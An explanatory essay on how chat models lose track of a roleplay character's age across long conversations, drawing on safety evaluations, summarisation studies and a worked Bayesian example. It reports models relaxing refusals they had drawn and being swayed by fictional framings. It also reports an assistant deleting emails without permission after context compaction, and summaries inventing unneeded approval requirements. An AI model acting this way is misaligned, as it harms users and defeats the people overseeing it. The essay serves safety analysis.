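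The margins of error also allow a rough estimate of the number of conversations. If "84% ± 6" is an ordinary 95% interval, the number is about 0.84 × 0.16 × (1.96 / 0.06)², or a little over 140. A model that fails in 1% of conversations would still get a perfect score on a test of 140 about a quarter of the time. The true uncertainty may be larger, because conversations that share a specification resemble one another. In the company's new suite on influence operations, for example, 16 scenarios produced ten conversations each.

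Results don't seem to have changed much in later releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, describes the model's child-safety results as comparable to those of Opus 5. In other areas, Opus 5.5 improved in long conversations about biological weapons but got worse in those about surveillance and influence operations, so a newer model isn't necessarily better at handling escalation. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the system card for Fable 5.1's successor in November, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

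### Why the gap is not the effect of length

The scores of 99.90 and 84 come from different tasks and measure different things, so the difference between them does not show that a long conversation makes Fable 5.1 about 16 percentage points less safe.

Part of the gap arises because a conversation gives the model several chances to fail. If each of ten replies has a 99.90% chance of being harmless, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are harmless is 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%. This would explain about one point of the gap. The other 15 points could come from the model's judgment getting worse as a conversation goes on. These conversations could also be harder from the first message, since a user with a plausible reason for asking is harder to judge than one who makes a blatant request.

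To measure the effect of length, researchers would need to use the same request each time. They could place it after two, twenty and eighty turns of otherwise similar conversation and compare the replies. They could also put all the earlier messages into one long prompt, as Laban and colleagues did, to check whether the turns matter or only the amount of text.

The conversations also cover much more than fiction. Anthropic mentions users who ask about grooming under an academic or protective pretext, try to normalize child marriage, or want technical help with systems for producing or spreading abuse material. Some answers failed because they gave more detail about grooming than the company wanted, though it notes that protective literature contains the same information.

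Neither card gives a separate score for roleplay or for characters of uncertain age, so the 16% of conversations that Fable 5.1 handled badly doesn't measure how often it writes a romance involving a minor. The rate for a character like Mara could be much lower, because the model may rarely agree to such a scene. It could also be higher, because most of the test requests are recognizably harmful once the model understands them, while the guardian's form and the tenth-grade class are harmless in themselves.

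### Fictional framings and judgments that don't last

Anthropic's reviewers read the transcripts, and their observations are in some ways more useful for Mara's case than the scores. Anthropic reports that across several areas of risk, Opus 5 failed mostly when users presented a request as a mockup, a piece of fiction or a roleplay. The model then sometimes wrote things it might have declined if the user's intent had been more clearly harmful.

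Reviewers found a similar weakness in Fable 5.1, which was somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor to framings that made a harmful request seem legitimate. In tests on violent extremism, for example, it was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist character when the user gave an academic or historical reason.

Every roleplay is fictional, so a model that treated "this is a story" as a warning sign would be suspicious of the logbook, the lighthouse and every other harmless plot. It would do better to ask whether the fiction removes what makes the content harmful. A fictional theft harms no museum, but a romance with a fictional schoolgirl is still prohibited because the rule covers fiction. The framing therefore shows only that Mara isn't a real person.

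The reviewers also found that Fable 5.1 didn't always maintain a safety judgment throughout a long conversation. It sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes "relaxed a line it had already drawn". Anthropic says that neither pattern was pervasive and that the claude.ai system prompt partly corrects them, but it lists the problem as still needing work.

A model is sometimes right to reverse a refusal. If it declines a romance on turn 90 because of the tenth-grade class, and the user then shows that Mara leads the class, the model should change its mind. But if it writes the same scene on turn 95 after only friendly conversation about ship models, it has made a mistake, because the doubt that led it to refuse is still unresolved. *BeliefShift* distinguishes these two cases as revision and drift. A model that records why it refused is more likely to tell them apart,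 since it can check whether later turns resolve the doubt.

### What a system prompt changes

The effect of the system prompt is easier to interpret than the gap between single requests and conversations, because Anthropic ran the same kind of test with and without the prompt. With the prompt, the share of conversations with a failure fell from 16% to none for Fable 5.1 and from 14% to 1% for Opus 5. The two Opus 5 scores are slightly less comparable, because the one without the prompt includes some runs in which the model could not reason before answering, while on claude.ai it always could. Fable 5.1 reasoned first in both conditions.

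The prompt also added few unnecessary refusals in these tests. Fable 5.1 refused none of the acceptable child-safety requests without it and 0.17% with it. Sonnet 5 refused 0.63% without it and 1.35% with it. But these requests were all single messages. The multi-turn tests use a simulated user who is trying to reach something harmful, so they can't measure how often a model would interrupt an innocent story of eighty turns. A model that stopped the search for the logbook because of one guardian's form could still do very well on them. A fair test for roleplay would also need long conversations in which nothing is wrong, such as the one where Mara turns out to lead the class.

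In conversations about suicide and self-harm, the prompt raised Fable 5.1's score from 60% to 94% and Opus 5's from 69% to 90%, but both models still had some failures.

The company runs some tests without a system prompt, even though its own app always has one. In a post on how Claude handles self-harm, Anthropic explains that this gives a clearer view of a model's underlying tendencies. Such tests also matter to developers who build their own products through an API, because they don't get the claude.ai prompt automatically.

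Roleplay apps usually have a system prompt, so neither the 84% nor the 100% applies to them directly. A prompt that tells the model to stay in character but doesn't mention age could leave its behavior unchanged, or make it worse by giving it a reason not to interrupt the roleplay. An app that adds a clear rule about minors should do better, but these scores don't measure how much better.

Correcting a model through its prompt is quicker than retraining it. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it said that updates to the claude.ai prompt had largely fixed some weaknesses in child safety, and that it was working to address them in training for future models. There is no sign of progress yet in the scores without a prompt, which were 88% for Fable 5 and 84% for Fable 5.1, a difference within the margin of error. For now, an operator who leaves out the prompt loses much of the protection.

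### Reminders during a conversation

A system prompt comes at the start of a conversation, so it may lose influence as the story grows. An obvious remedy is to repeat the important part from time to time. *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, a small study by Liu, Zheng and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, compared this remedy with two alternatives.

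The researchers created nine simulated users and gave each three 12-turn conversations, 27 in all. For each user, one conversation had periodic grounding (prompts at intervals to steer the model back), one had a single safety framing at the start, and one had no intervention. Two OpenAI models, which were not shown the interventions, graded how far the tested model endorsed unsupported beliefs in each conversation, on a scale from -1 to 4.

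Periodic grounding lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% interval 0.32 to 0.73). This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. There are 512 (2⁹) ways to assign plus or minus signs to the differences within the nine pairs of conversations, and only four give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one, which makes the p-value 0.0078.

However, the reminders were no better than the single framing. The average difference was 0.03 points, and the interval ran from 0.20 in one direction to 0.18 in the other. Any extra benefit from repetition was probably well below half a point in these conversations. Reminders might still help in a longer roleplay, because twelve turns may be too few for an opening instruction to fade. Mara's guardian doesn't appear until after turn 60.

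The graders may also have picked up hints about which intervention a conversation had received, since a simple program could identify it from the style of the replies in 56% of cases, compared with 33% by chance. The study used only nine simulated users, and it measured unsupported beliefs, not child safety.

Still, the problem in Mara's story is close to one of unsupported beliefs. If the model assumes on turn 86 that she leads the tenth-grade class, and every later reply builds on that, the assumption can start to look like fact. A general reminder to avoid romance with minors would not correct this, because the model is already treating Mara as an adult. The reminder would have to restate the evidence: the user gave her age as 22, she needed a guardian's signature, and nobody has explained her role in the class.

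### Two models under the same pressure

Sheoran and Hao's medical test shows that long conversations don't affect all models alike. They took 466 questions on which a chatbot could give patients harmful or discriminatory answers, and extended each into a four-turn conversation. GPT-4o-mini played the user, reading the whole conversation so far and choosing each follow-up to get a worse answer. It also graded every reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a grade of 3 or more as unsafe.

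On the first turn, GPT-4.1-mini gave unsafe replies to 34.8% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31.8%, so a test with single questions would have rated the two models about equally safe. By the fourth turn, GPT-4.1-mini's rate had risen to 78.8%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's had fallen to 4.1%.

Sheoran and Hao suggest that GPT-4.1-mini treated the growing conversation as a sign that the user was legitimate, while Claude treated the persistence as a reason for suspicion. They call this a hypothesis because they couldn't inspect how either company had trained its model. The part about Claude has some support, since Claude explicitly pointed out the manipulation in 0.9% of its first replies and 38.8% of its fourth. This shows that a model that judges the whole conversation can become safer as evidence accumulates.

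However, Claude's result depended on the simulated user. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the user's messages, the share of unsafe replies on the second turn was 49.4% instead of 28.3%. The later turns of that version are unreliable because the program passed on refusals. A model can thus look much more robust against a clumsy simulated user than against a skillful one.

Scripted follow-ups also produced fewer failures than follow-ups adapted to the model's replies. With the script, GPT-4.1-mini's failure rate reached 58.6% on the fourth turn, about 20 points lower than with the adaptive user. Users in real roleplay respond to whatever the model writes, so a test that sends every model the same prepared messages would probably underestimate how far a story can drift.

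In both this test and a Japanese one, most of the change came early. GPT-4.1-mini reached 77.7% by the second turn and barely moved after that. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests models on medical ethics in Japanese, found that the median safety score fell from about 9.5 to 6.5 at the first follow-up and to 5.5 at the next. Models with special medical training fell below 4. A single follow-up can therefore cause most of the decline in safety, so a company that starts checking for problems only after fifty turns may start too late.

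None of these figures can be used as a failure rate for roleplay. The models are no longer current, they had no system prompts, and a third of their first answers were already unsafe, compared with roughly one in a thousand in the child-safety tests of Fable 5.1. Also, a patient who asks for the same dangerous advice four times is plainly pressing for it, but a user who mentions Mara's school four times may just be writing about a school. A model that became more suspicious with every mention could end up refusing harmless fiction.

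### A classifier that warns the model

Sheoran and Hao also tried a safeguard on GPT-4.1-mini. A classifier labeled each user message as harmless or as one of five kinds of medical risk, taking the earlier conversation into account. If it found a risk, the program put a short warning before the message, naming the risk and describing how the model should behave. The program didn't block anything, so the response still depended on the model.

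With these warnings, unsafe replies on the fourth turn fell from 78.8% to 26.6%, even though the classifier named the type of risk correctly 95.5% of the time on the first turn and only 48.5% on the fourth. It mistook at most 7% of risky messages for harmless ones on any turn, so nearly every message still got some kind of warning.

This makes it hard to attribute the result to the classifier. The experiment did not test a general warning on every message, which might have worked about as well on these conversations. The result mainly supports placing a warning right before the reply, which is also where a reminder about Mara's age would go.

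The classifier matters when most messages are harmless, but it wrongly flagged 45 of 100 harmless prompts. When the researchers used Claude Sonnet instead, it flagged 16. Sheoran and Hao go too far in concluding that a deployed system would wrongly flag nearly half of patients' safe questions. They took the prompts from XSTest, a collection of safe requests that look unsafe, so ordinary questions should cause fewer false alarms. They also counted flags rather than refusals, and a model may still answer a flagged question.

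Even a lower rate of false flags would be a serious problem for roleplay, because so few stories involve a character who seems to be a child. If ten of 1,000 romances did, a classifier with the weaker one's error rates would catch nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 446 of the other 990, so only about 2% of its flags would be right. A classifier with the better one's error rates would wrongly flag about 158, and about 6% of its flags would be right. The figure of ten is invented, but the share of correct flags stays low as long as such stories are rare.

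So a program that ended the story at every flag would mostly end stories about adults. If the flag only makes the model recheck the evidence, a false alarm does very little harm.

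## How truncation and summaries lose or change a character's age

A model can recheck only the evidence that is still in its context window, and summaries often leave evidence out. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that summaries and other shortening methods kept only 17% of users' standing instructions on average. Losing some of the evidence about a character's age may be worse than losing all of it. If a summary keeps "Mara, 22" but omits the guardian's form and the tenth-grade class, the model sees a clear description of an adult and no sign that anything is missing.

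Most experiments on summaries involve coding or office work, and none tracked a character's age. They show how easily details disappear in general, but not how often a roleplay loses a character's age.

### Four ways to handle a long roleplay

The simplest method is truncation, which drops the oldest turns. LlamaIndex's *Chat Summary Memory Buffer*, a guide for software developers, cautions that this removes potentially relevant information. Suppose Mara's guardian is mentioned on turn 65 and her class on turn 85, and the program has room for forty turns. On turn 90, the model can see both cues but not her stated age of 22. The mention of the guardian drops out on turn 106 and the class on turn 126. A model that declined a romance on turn 90 might therefore write it on turn 130, although the story never explained either detail.

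A rolling summary keeps some information from older turns. SillyTavern can send a model the previous summary, the messages that followed it and an instruction to summarize them, and the result replaces the previous summary. In Mara's story, the first summary covers turns 1 to 50 and omits her age. The model that writes the second summary receives only the first summary and the newer turns, so it can't restore "22" unless someone repeated it in those turns. The second summary may include the form and the class, or leave out either one.

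With retrieval, the program stores the whole chat and adds relevant past messages to the context, as SillyTavern's Chat Vectorization feature does. Such features usually convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then choose the passages closest in meaning to the latest messages. If Anselm has just found a torn page, the search will mostly return scenes about the logbook. A direct search for Mara's age would probably find "Mara is 22", but it could miss the guardian's form, which doesn't mention an age.

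Retrieval can also confuse similar passages. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) searched sets of documents that were nearly identical except for one value, and the right document came first only 20% of the time. A story that gives the ages of Mara and three cousins in similar sentences could cause the same problem.

The fourth method is to keep a fixed character description in every request. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found that this kind of protection works well for rules. When a program summarized the conversation but preserved the system message, models broke the rules in that message no more often than before, but when the same rules were in a user's message, violations rose by 50 percentage points after summarization.

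However, a fixed description preserves only what its creator included, and Mara's doesn't give her age. If the creator added "22", the program would always keep that evidence that she is an adult, but it would still eventually drop the guardian's form and the class, which suggest she isn't, along with the old turns.

### Four errors about Mara's age

The first error is losing the original story's statement that Mara is an adult. If she leads the tenth-grade class, the model will probably refuse unnecessarily, which the user can try to correct.

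A model can also lose a statement that a character is a minor. Suppose the user introduced Mara as a sixteen-year-old who works at the museum on weekends. A summary that calls her "a guide at a maritime museum" would be accurate, but most readers would picture an adult. This is more dangerous than losing "22", because the remaining text gives the model no reason to question her age. A user who wants the romance also has no reason to correct the mistake.

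In the third error, the summary keeps "22", which looks like a lasting fact about the character, and drops conflicting cues, such as a form she needed one afternoon, which look like passing events. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) reports that memory systems that condense conversations into lists of facts lose one-off details they don't identify as stable. Similarly, *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) found that after three rounds of summarizing, 62.0% of general knowledge survived, compared with 31.5% of facts about particular events.

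As a rough illustration, assume "22" survives at the rate for general knowledge, each cue survives at the rate for particular events, and the three outcomes are independent. The chance of keeping "22" and losing both cues is then 0.62 × 0.685², or about 29%, while the chance of keeping all three is 0.62 × 0.315², or about 6%. The real figures could be very different, especially since an age the user mentions once is also a one-off detail. But the calculation shows how a modest difference in survival rates can fairly often produce a summary that keeps the stated age and loses the cues.

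This error is hard to detect. "Mara, 22, is a museum guide who is looking for a logbook" contains no contradiction, and every part of it comes from the story, so a program that checks whether the story supports each statement would approve it. To find the error, the program has to list the age cues in the original turns and look for each one in the summary. That requires access to the original turns and a reason to search them for age cues.

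Later turns can make the error even harder to find. The model reads "22", writes Mara as an adult, and includes those replies in the next summary. After several rounds, the summary may mention her apartment and her years at the museum, which the model invented to fit the surviving number. Summaries can also introduce contradictions, like the sleeping dragon that chases a prince, but a careful reader may notice those.

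The fourth error is recording a tentative inference as a fact. If Anselm says that Mara is "probably still in school", the model may write in its summary that she is a student. Or it may write that she teaches tenth grade, because that seemed the most sensible reading of an ambiguous line. Either version removes the uncertainty without new evidence.

### How much survives a summary

Zahn and Chana tested how much is lost through repeated summaries by placing 20 project decisions in an 88-turn conversation. Each decision came up once, in passing, much as a character's age might. One set the retry limit at seven instead of the usual three. After one summary, 91% of the decisions were intact, after two 62%, and after three 46%. The model kept working confidently and contradicted the decisions it had lost.

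The model did better when the researchers asked it about missing facts directly. They compressed 2,000 facts about drugs to about a thirty-seventh of their length, then tested the model on 20 of them. It answered 40% correctly, said it lacked the information for the other 60%, and invented nothing. So a model that has lost Mara's age may well admit it if asked, but a story can run for hundreds of turns without anyone asking.

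Stronger models also lose details when they summarize. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave models long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. The first summary dropped about one rule on average, and the tenth dropped nearly two. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7, although the prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist.

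The same researchers examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user instructions. Summaries kept 81% of the instructions. They lost only 6% of those about what to build, but roughly 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task. In the museum story, the model can continue the search for the logbook without knowing Mara's age, so its summary may leave her age out, even though a later romance would make it essential.

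The 17% average that Wang and colleagues found is lower partly because their test was unusually hard. They inserted 15 instructions into 50 long contexts in each of three settings, giving 750 cases for each method. The chat setting joined an average of 128 separate conversations, grouped by topic, so an instruction often had little to do with what followed. A roleplay is usually more coherent, so its summaries may keep more. Even so, keeping only the five latest turns preserved none of the instructions, and GPT-5.4-mini's retention ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the setting.

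Instructions generally survived better if they were repeated or came near the end of a conversation. This would make a summary more likely to lose "22", which appears once in the first message, than the later cues. But a summarizer may also keep the number because it looks like a stable fact. Which effect is stronger is hard to say without a test on roleplay, so a developer should expect some summaries to lose the age and others to lose the cues.

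Shorter summaries are also riskier. When Chen reduced the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%. Summary quality varied between models. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of tests when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used DeepSeek's. A company that uses a cheaper model to summarize its roleplays therefore needs to test that model too, even if the model that plays Mara follows rules reliably.

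These losses changed what the models did. Across seven models, Chen recorded no violations while the rule was in context and a 30% violation rate after a summary. When the summary had kept the rule, the rate was zero. Wang and colleagues asked an assistant to suggest emails to delete but told it not to act without permission. It deleted none before the summary but deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions afterward. Restating the instruction reduced this to 13 sessions, so restoring lost information doesn't guarantee that a model will act on it.

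Chen found that violations rose by only 6 points for rules that models already follow because of their training, compared with 50 for rules specific to one organization. A ban on romance involving minors probably belongs with the first group, so a model should still follow it after a summary. But training can't supply the fact that Mara is in tenth grade, so if the summary drops that fact, the model could remember the rule and still fail to apply it.

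*MOOM* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test to roleplay. They collected 28 Chinese roleplay conversations averaging 600 turns and wrote 1,068 multiple-choice questions about details in them. Their memory system, which summarizes the plot and separately extracts a profile of the user's character, answered 84% correctly with its largest model. Three other memory systems scored between 61% and 69% with the same model. In another comparison, a model scored 85% when it could read the full conversations and 84% with nine retrieved memories. A good memory system can therefore work almost as well as the full text when each question concerns a single detail.

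Several details about Mara's age conflict, and this system could hide the conflict. When an attribute that it treats as fixed gets a new value, the new value replaces the old one. If a program handled age this way, whichever of "15" and "22" came later would erase the other, and the profile would not show that the story had given two ages.

Keeping the original wording helps with simple recall. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) planted four facts in each of 50 conversations of 50 turns each. A model recalled 12.5% of the facts when given only the last five turns, 19.0% when given summaries, and 93.5% when given passages retrieved from the original text. However, the program could use the test questions to find the right passages, whereas a cue about Mara's age helps only if the program searches for it.

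### When a guess becomes a fact

Some memory products rewrite conversations as short factual statements, which can remove expressions of doubt. For *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) wrote office conversations in which someone mentions early on that an employee, Alice, has been promoted to administrator. Two products, mem0 and LangMem, turned the conversations into stored facts, which a model then used to decide whether to grant Alice access to files.

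If a later message said that Alice had lost the role, both products updated their notes and the model wrongly granted no requests. If the change happened outside the conversation, both products kept the promotion as a plain, current fact in all four test conversations. The model then wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with one product and 12 of 16 with the other. The sample is tiny, but it shows how a statement can stay in the notes after it stops being true. "Mara is in tenth grade" could likewise remain after the story has moved ten years ahead.

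Kwon also found that models wrongly granted 81% of requests when a note stated that Alice was an administrator, but between 0% and 40% when it said she "probably" was. A summary that drops the word "probably" can therefore change a model's decision. Storing the original message avoids this by preserving the hedge.

A summary can also add a rule nobody gave. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested small open models on record-keeping, reporting and coding tasks. On new tasks, between 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries contained a restriction the record didn't support, and between 0.1% and 1.3% contained an unsupported permission. In one example, the system rejected a request because it named the wrong target. In the summary, this became an approval requirement, and the model that continued the work requested approval it didn't need.

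Similarly, if the model declines a romance in a roleplay because Mara's age is unclear, the summary might record that she is a minor. Anselm's later explanation would then seem to contradict an established fact. A summary might also record that the user confirmed that Mara is an adult when the user only continued the scene. If each summary had a 2% chance of such an error, the chance of at least one in ten independent summaries would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

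Chu cut the share of summaries with unsupported restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks by changing one sentence in the instructions. The original sentence mentioned vaguely that some actions needed approval, and the replacement explained where such requirements came from. A roleplay summarizer could have a similarly specific instruction, such as to record an age as stated only when a message gives it outright and to quote any other clue word for word.

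### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes meant to keep ChatGPT from losing important warning signs. They cover earlier parts of a user's conversations that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, separate from the memory that personalizes ChatGPT, and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

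The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, not the ages of fictional characters. OpenAI says it may later explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. Mental health specialists advised the company on when to create a note, how much earlier context the note might need and how long the model should consider that context.

OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's policies and training to help it recognize risks that build up gradually. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, they improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

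These gains are encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. If the figures are relative, a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The tests also used difficult cases that OpenAI designed for this purpose. The notes may have contributed little to the gains within single conversations, since OpenAI presents the notes mainly as a way to carry information from one conversation to another. The gains across conversations are better evidence that the notes help, although the new training may explain part of those gains too.

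In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The model seems to have been better at choosing what to record than at recording it correctly. An average score can't be converted into an error rate, but even a one-digit mistake can be serious if it changes a character's age from 17 to 18. OpenAI also found no meaningful user preference between ordinary replies written with the notes and those written without them, which suggests that a narrow safety record doesn't have to make ordinary conversations worse.

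### A record of the evidence about age

A roleplay program could keep a similar record for each character, separate from the summary. It would list every stated age and age cue, who supplied it, when it appeared, and whether the story later resolved any conflict. After turn 85, Mara's record might look like this.

| When | Supplied by | What the story established | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
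| First message | User | Mara is 22 | Stated age | Possibly in conflict with turn 85 |
| Turn 65 | User | Mara needs her guardian's signature | Age cue | Unexplained |
| Turn 85 | Model | Mara will be late because of "her tenth-grade class" | Age cue | Unclear whether she attends or leads it |

If the user explains on turn 90 that Mara leads the class, the program adds a fourth line and marks the cue from turn 85 as explained. It keeps the original line so a later reader can see what changed and why. The guardian's signature remains unexplained, because leading the class does not account for it.

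The record should leave out any verdict such as "adult" or "minor". The model should judge separately how much each cue counts, and it may need to do so again when new evidence appears. Storing a verdict would repeat the fourth error by turning an uncertain inference into a fact.

Recording who supplied each detail helps when one seems wrong. If the user had written the line about the class, the model would have more reason to think it was meant to be part of the story. The turn number also lets the program retrieve the surrounding scene, which might show that Mara was joking or remembering her school days.

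*Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) supports using labeled fields. Kwon wrote 60 claims in two forms, one with the source and degree of certainty in labeled fields and the other with the same information in parentheses. Two Claude models then compressed the notes to very short lengths. The labels raised the share of notes that kept this information by about 15 percentage points on both models. Kwon retested one of the models on a second set of 60 claims and got almost the same result.

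The labeled form did worst on claims whose sources disagreed, because it had only one field for the source. Kwon suggests allowing several sources but didn't test this. Sources also disagree about Mara's age, so her record has a line for each piece of evidence instead of a single field for her age.

Wang and colleagues come closest to testing such a record. They had a small model read each user message, copy any standing instruction into a separate list and attach the list to the summary. The list contained more than 90% of the instructions in all three settings, and models complied in 93% to 96% of tests, up from about 54% with the summaries alone.

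The program reads only the user's messages, so it would miss the tenth-grade class. An age record would have to include the model's replies too.

### Cost, mistakes and privacy

The record would take up little space for most services. Twenty short entries would probably use less than 1,000 tokens, or 0.2% of a 500,000-token conversation. The same record could fill nearly half the context window of an old model limited to 2,048 tokens. The program could send such a model only the unresolved entries and the latest stated age, and keep the rest in storage.

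Building the record takes some extra computing. The program that Wang and colleagues built took at most 13 seconds to process a 100,000-token history. Histories in the slowest setting averaged 257 user messages, so this is about a twentieth of a second per message. Processing the model's replies too would at least double the number of messages, but the program could do this in the background while the user types.

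Accuracy is a bigger concern. Age cues such as a guardian's signature are harder to recognize than instructions such as "don't delete anything until I confirm", because the reader has to infer the age. A program that catches 90% of instructions could catch far fewer age cues. It might also assign a cue to the wrong character, or fill the record with weak cues such as a fondness for cartoons. Exact quotations and turn numbers make these mistakes easier to correct, but they don't help with cues the program missed.

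An incomplete record could make matters worse if the model trusts it too much. A record that contains "22" but neither cue repeats the third error in a form that looks more official. The model should therefore use the record alongside the conversation and still read whatever turns remain. Before a romance begins, the program could also search the stored chat again for cues that the record missed.

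A record that sounds too alarming would cause the opposite problem. In Kwon's access experiment, all three models referred every decision to someone else when told to distrust the stored note, even when the note was correct. When they had a second, reliable source to check, they made the right decisions. In a roleplay, the user can often provide that second source by explaining the ambiguous line. The record should therefore prompt the model to ask a specific question, such as whether Mara leads the class, not to distrust the whole story.

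The privacy objection applies even to an accurate record. People write things in fiction that they wouldn't want in a file about themselves, and a note such as "possible minor in a romantic story" could look like an accusation to an employee, a hacker or a court that sees it years later without the story. A program could also confuse the character with the user and record that the user needs a guardian's signature.

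OpenAI's restrictions on purpose and storage time address part of this objection, but the company doesn't say how long it keeps the notes or describe a way for users to read or correct them. An age record could be more open, since it contains only details from a story that the user helped to write. If the user disputes an entry, the program can add the correction beside it, so that an honest user can fix a mistake but no one can erase an inconvenient cue.

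There is also less reason to keep an age record than a record of self-harm risk. A person at risk of self-harm may still be at risk in the next conversation, but a user who starts a new story can make Mara 30 and drop the old cues. The program can store the age record with the chat and delete both together, leaving no permanent note on the user's account. But if a service uses persistent memory to carry the same Mara into a new chat and brings along "22" from the old story, it should also bring the unexplained form and the tenth-grade class.

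## How a model should revise its judgment of a character's age

By turn 85, the story has established that Mara is 22, needs a guardian's signature and has a tenth-grade class. A model that has recorded these details correctly must still decide how much weight to give each one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how to do this. It requires numbers that nobody has measured for fictional characters, so every probability given for Mara here is invented for illustration.

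### Combining the evidence about Mara

A fictional character has no age outside the story, so "the probability that Mara is a minor" needs a definition. Here it means the share of all possible stories matching hers so far in which a careful reader, having read to the end, would take her to be under 18. The definition also covers a character like Lucy in the Australian case.

The rule is easiest to use with odds. When a new detail appears, the model multiplies its current odds that Mara is a minor by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more likely the detail is in a story about a minor than in one about an adult.

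Suppose the odds start at 199 to 1 that Mara is an adult, a 0.5% chance that she is a minor, because the user introduced her as 22 and she has a job. Suppose also that a guardian's signature is 3 times as likely to come up if she is a minor as if she is an adult, and "her tenth-grade class" 5 times as likely. The figure for the class is low because she may be its teacher. Then, on turn 88, the user writes that Mara's homeroom teacher (in American schools, the teacher who takes attendance each morning) wants to see her. Suppose this is 8 times as likely if she is a minor.

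| New detail | Times likelier if Mara is a minor | Chance she is a minor, judging by this detail alone | Chance she is a minor, judging by all details so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian's signature (turn 65) | 3 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Tenth-grade class (turn 85) | 5 | 2.5% | 7.0% |
| Homeroom teacher (turn 88) | 8 | 3.9% | 37.6% |

The last figure comes from 3 × 5 × 8 = 120, which makes the odds 120 to 199 and the chance 120 / (120 + 199), or 37.6%. A model that judged each message separately would never put the chance above 3.9%.

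Most turns in the story should barely change the odds that Mara is an adult. A 16-year-old is about as likely as a 22-year-old to search a museum for a logbook, so the likelihood ratio of such a scene is close to 1, and eighty of them are no evidence that she is an adult. If a system averaged suspicion scores over all the turns, the harmless ones would outweigh the few that matter. Roblox (2025), a gaming platform, avoids averages for this reason in Sentinel, its program for spotting adults who may be grooming children in its chats. Sentinel checks whether a few high-risk messages skew a user's pattern, and it sends a case to a human analyst after a continued pattern of suspicious messages, but not after just one. According to ROOST, which distributes open-source safety tools, Sentinel adds up weak signals over a rolling window of recent messages. In a long roleplay, the guardian's form could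 fall outside such a window before the homeroom teacher appears.

Some details make it less likely that a character is a minor. If Mara votes in a country where voters must be 18, and such a scene is a twentieth as likely for a minor as for an adult, the odds that she is a minor fall from 120:199 to 6:199, a probability of 2.9%.

The starting odds matter as much as the cues. If a summary has dropped "22" and says only that Mara is a museum guide, the model might start at 49 to 1 that she is an adult. The guardian's form alone would then put the chance that she is a minor at 5.8%, and all three details would put it at 71%. If the summary instead keeps "22" and drops the form and the class, the homeroom teacher is the only cue left, and the model's estimate is 3.9%, the same as if it had never read the earlier turns.

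### Details that overlap or have another explanation

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each detail adds something new. The class and the homeroom teacher both indicate that Mara attends high school, and almost every tenth grader has a teacher who takes attendance. If the model counts the two as one detail, at the higher ratio of 8, the odds are 3 × 8 = 24 to 199, a probability of 10.8%. Even this may be too high, since most high-school students also have a guardian who signs their forms.

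The difference between 37.6% and 10.8% illustrates a well-known problem. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) notes that programs which treat every piece of evidence as independent tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, although they usually rank cases in the right order. Elkan's remedy is to find by experiment which score corresponds to the probability one wants to act on. For roleplay, this would mean testing a model on stories where the researchers have already fixed every character's age.

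A model should therefore count each fact once, however often the story mentions it. A story set partly in a school may mention the school on every page, but the tenth mention adds almost no new evidence about how old Mara is. Repetition can still show how a story portrays someone, which is why it mattered in Lucy's case.

Counting signals mechanically can flag many harmless conversations. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) built 1,200 eight-turn conversations, half of which gradually became harmful while the other half covered similar topics harmlessly. They tested a simple formula that combined three warning signs, including how much the model had disclosed about particular people and places. When set to catch 90% of the harmful conversations, the formula also flagged 80 of the 120 harmless ones in the test, partly because harmless questions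 about people like Marie Curie produced more names than the harmful conversations did. A program that judged characters' ages by counting school words would make the same kind of mistake with a novel about a teacher.

GPT-4o-mini, which read each whole transcript, separated the harmful conversations from the harmless ones without an error. But these conversations came from templates, and real ones are messier. Two other models were almost perfect on template conversations. On conversations written by people, one still ranked a harmful conversation above a harmless one more than 99% of the time, but the other did so only about 70% of the time. Reading the whole transcript together is better than adding up scores, but it doesn't guarantee a good judgment.

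Flashbacks complicate the judgment because a cue describes a character's age at one point in the story. If the tenth-grade scene is a memory, it shows that Mara was once 15, which is consistent with her being 22 now. The model should attach each cue to a date in the story and judge how old Mara is in the current scene. A romance set inside the memory still involves a 15-year-old, however old Mara is when she remembers it. The same method applies to time skips. If Mara is 15 in one chapter and the next takes place ten years later, she is 25 there.

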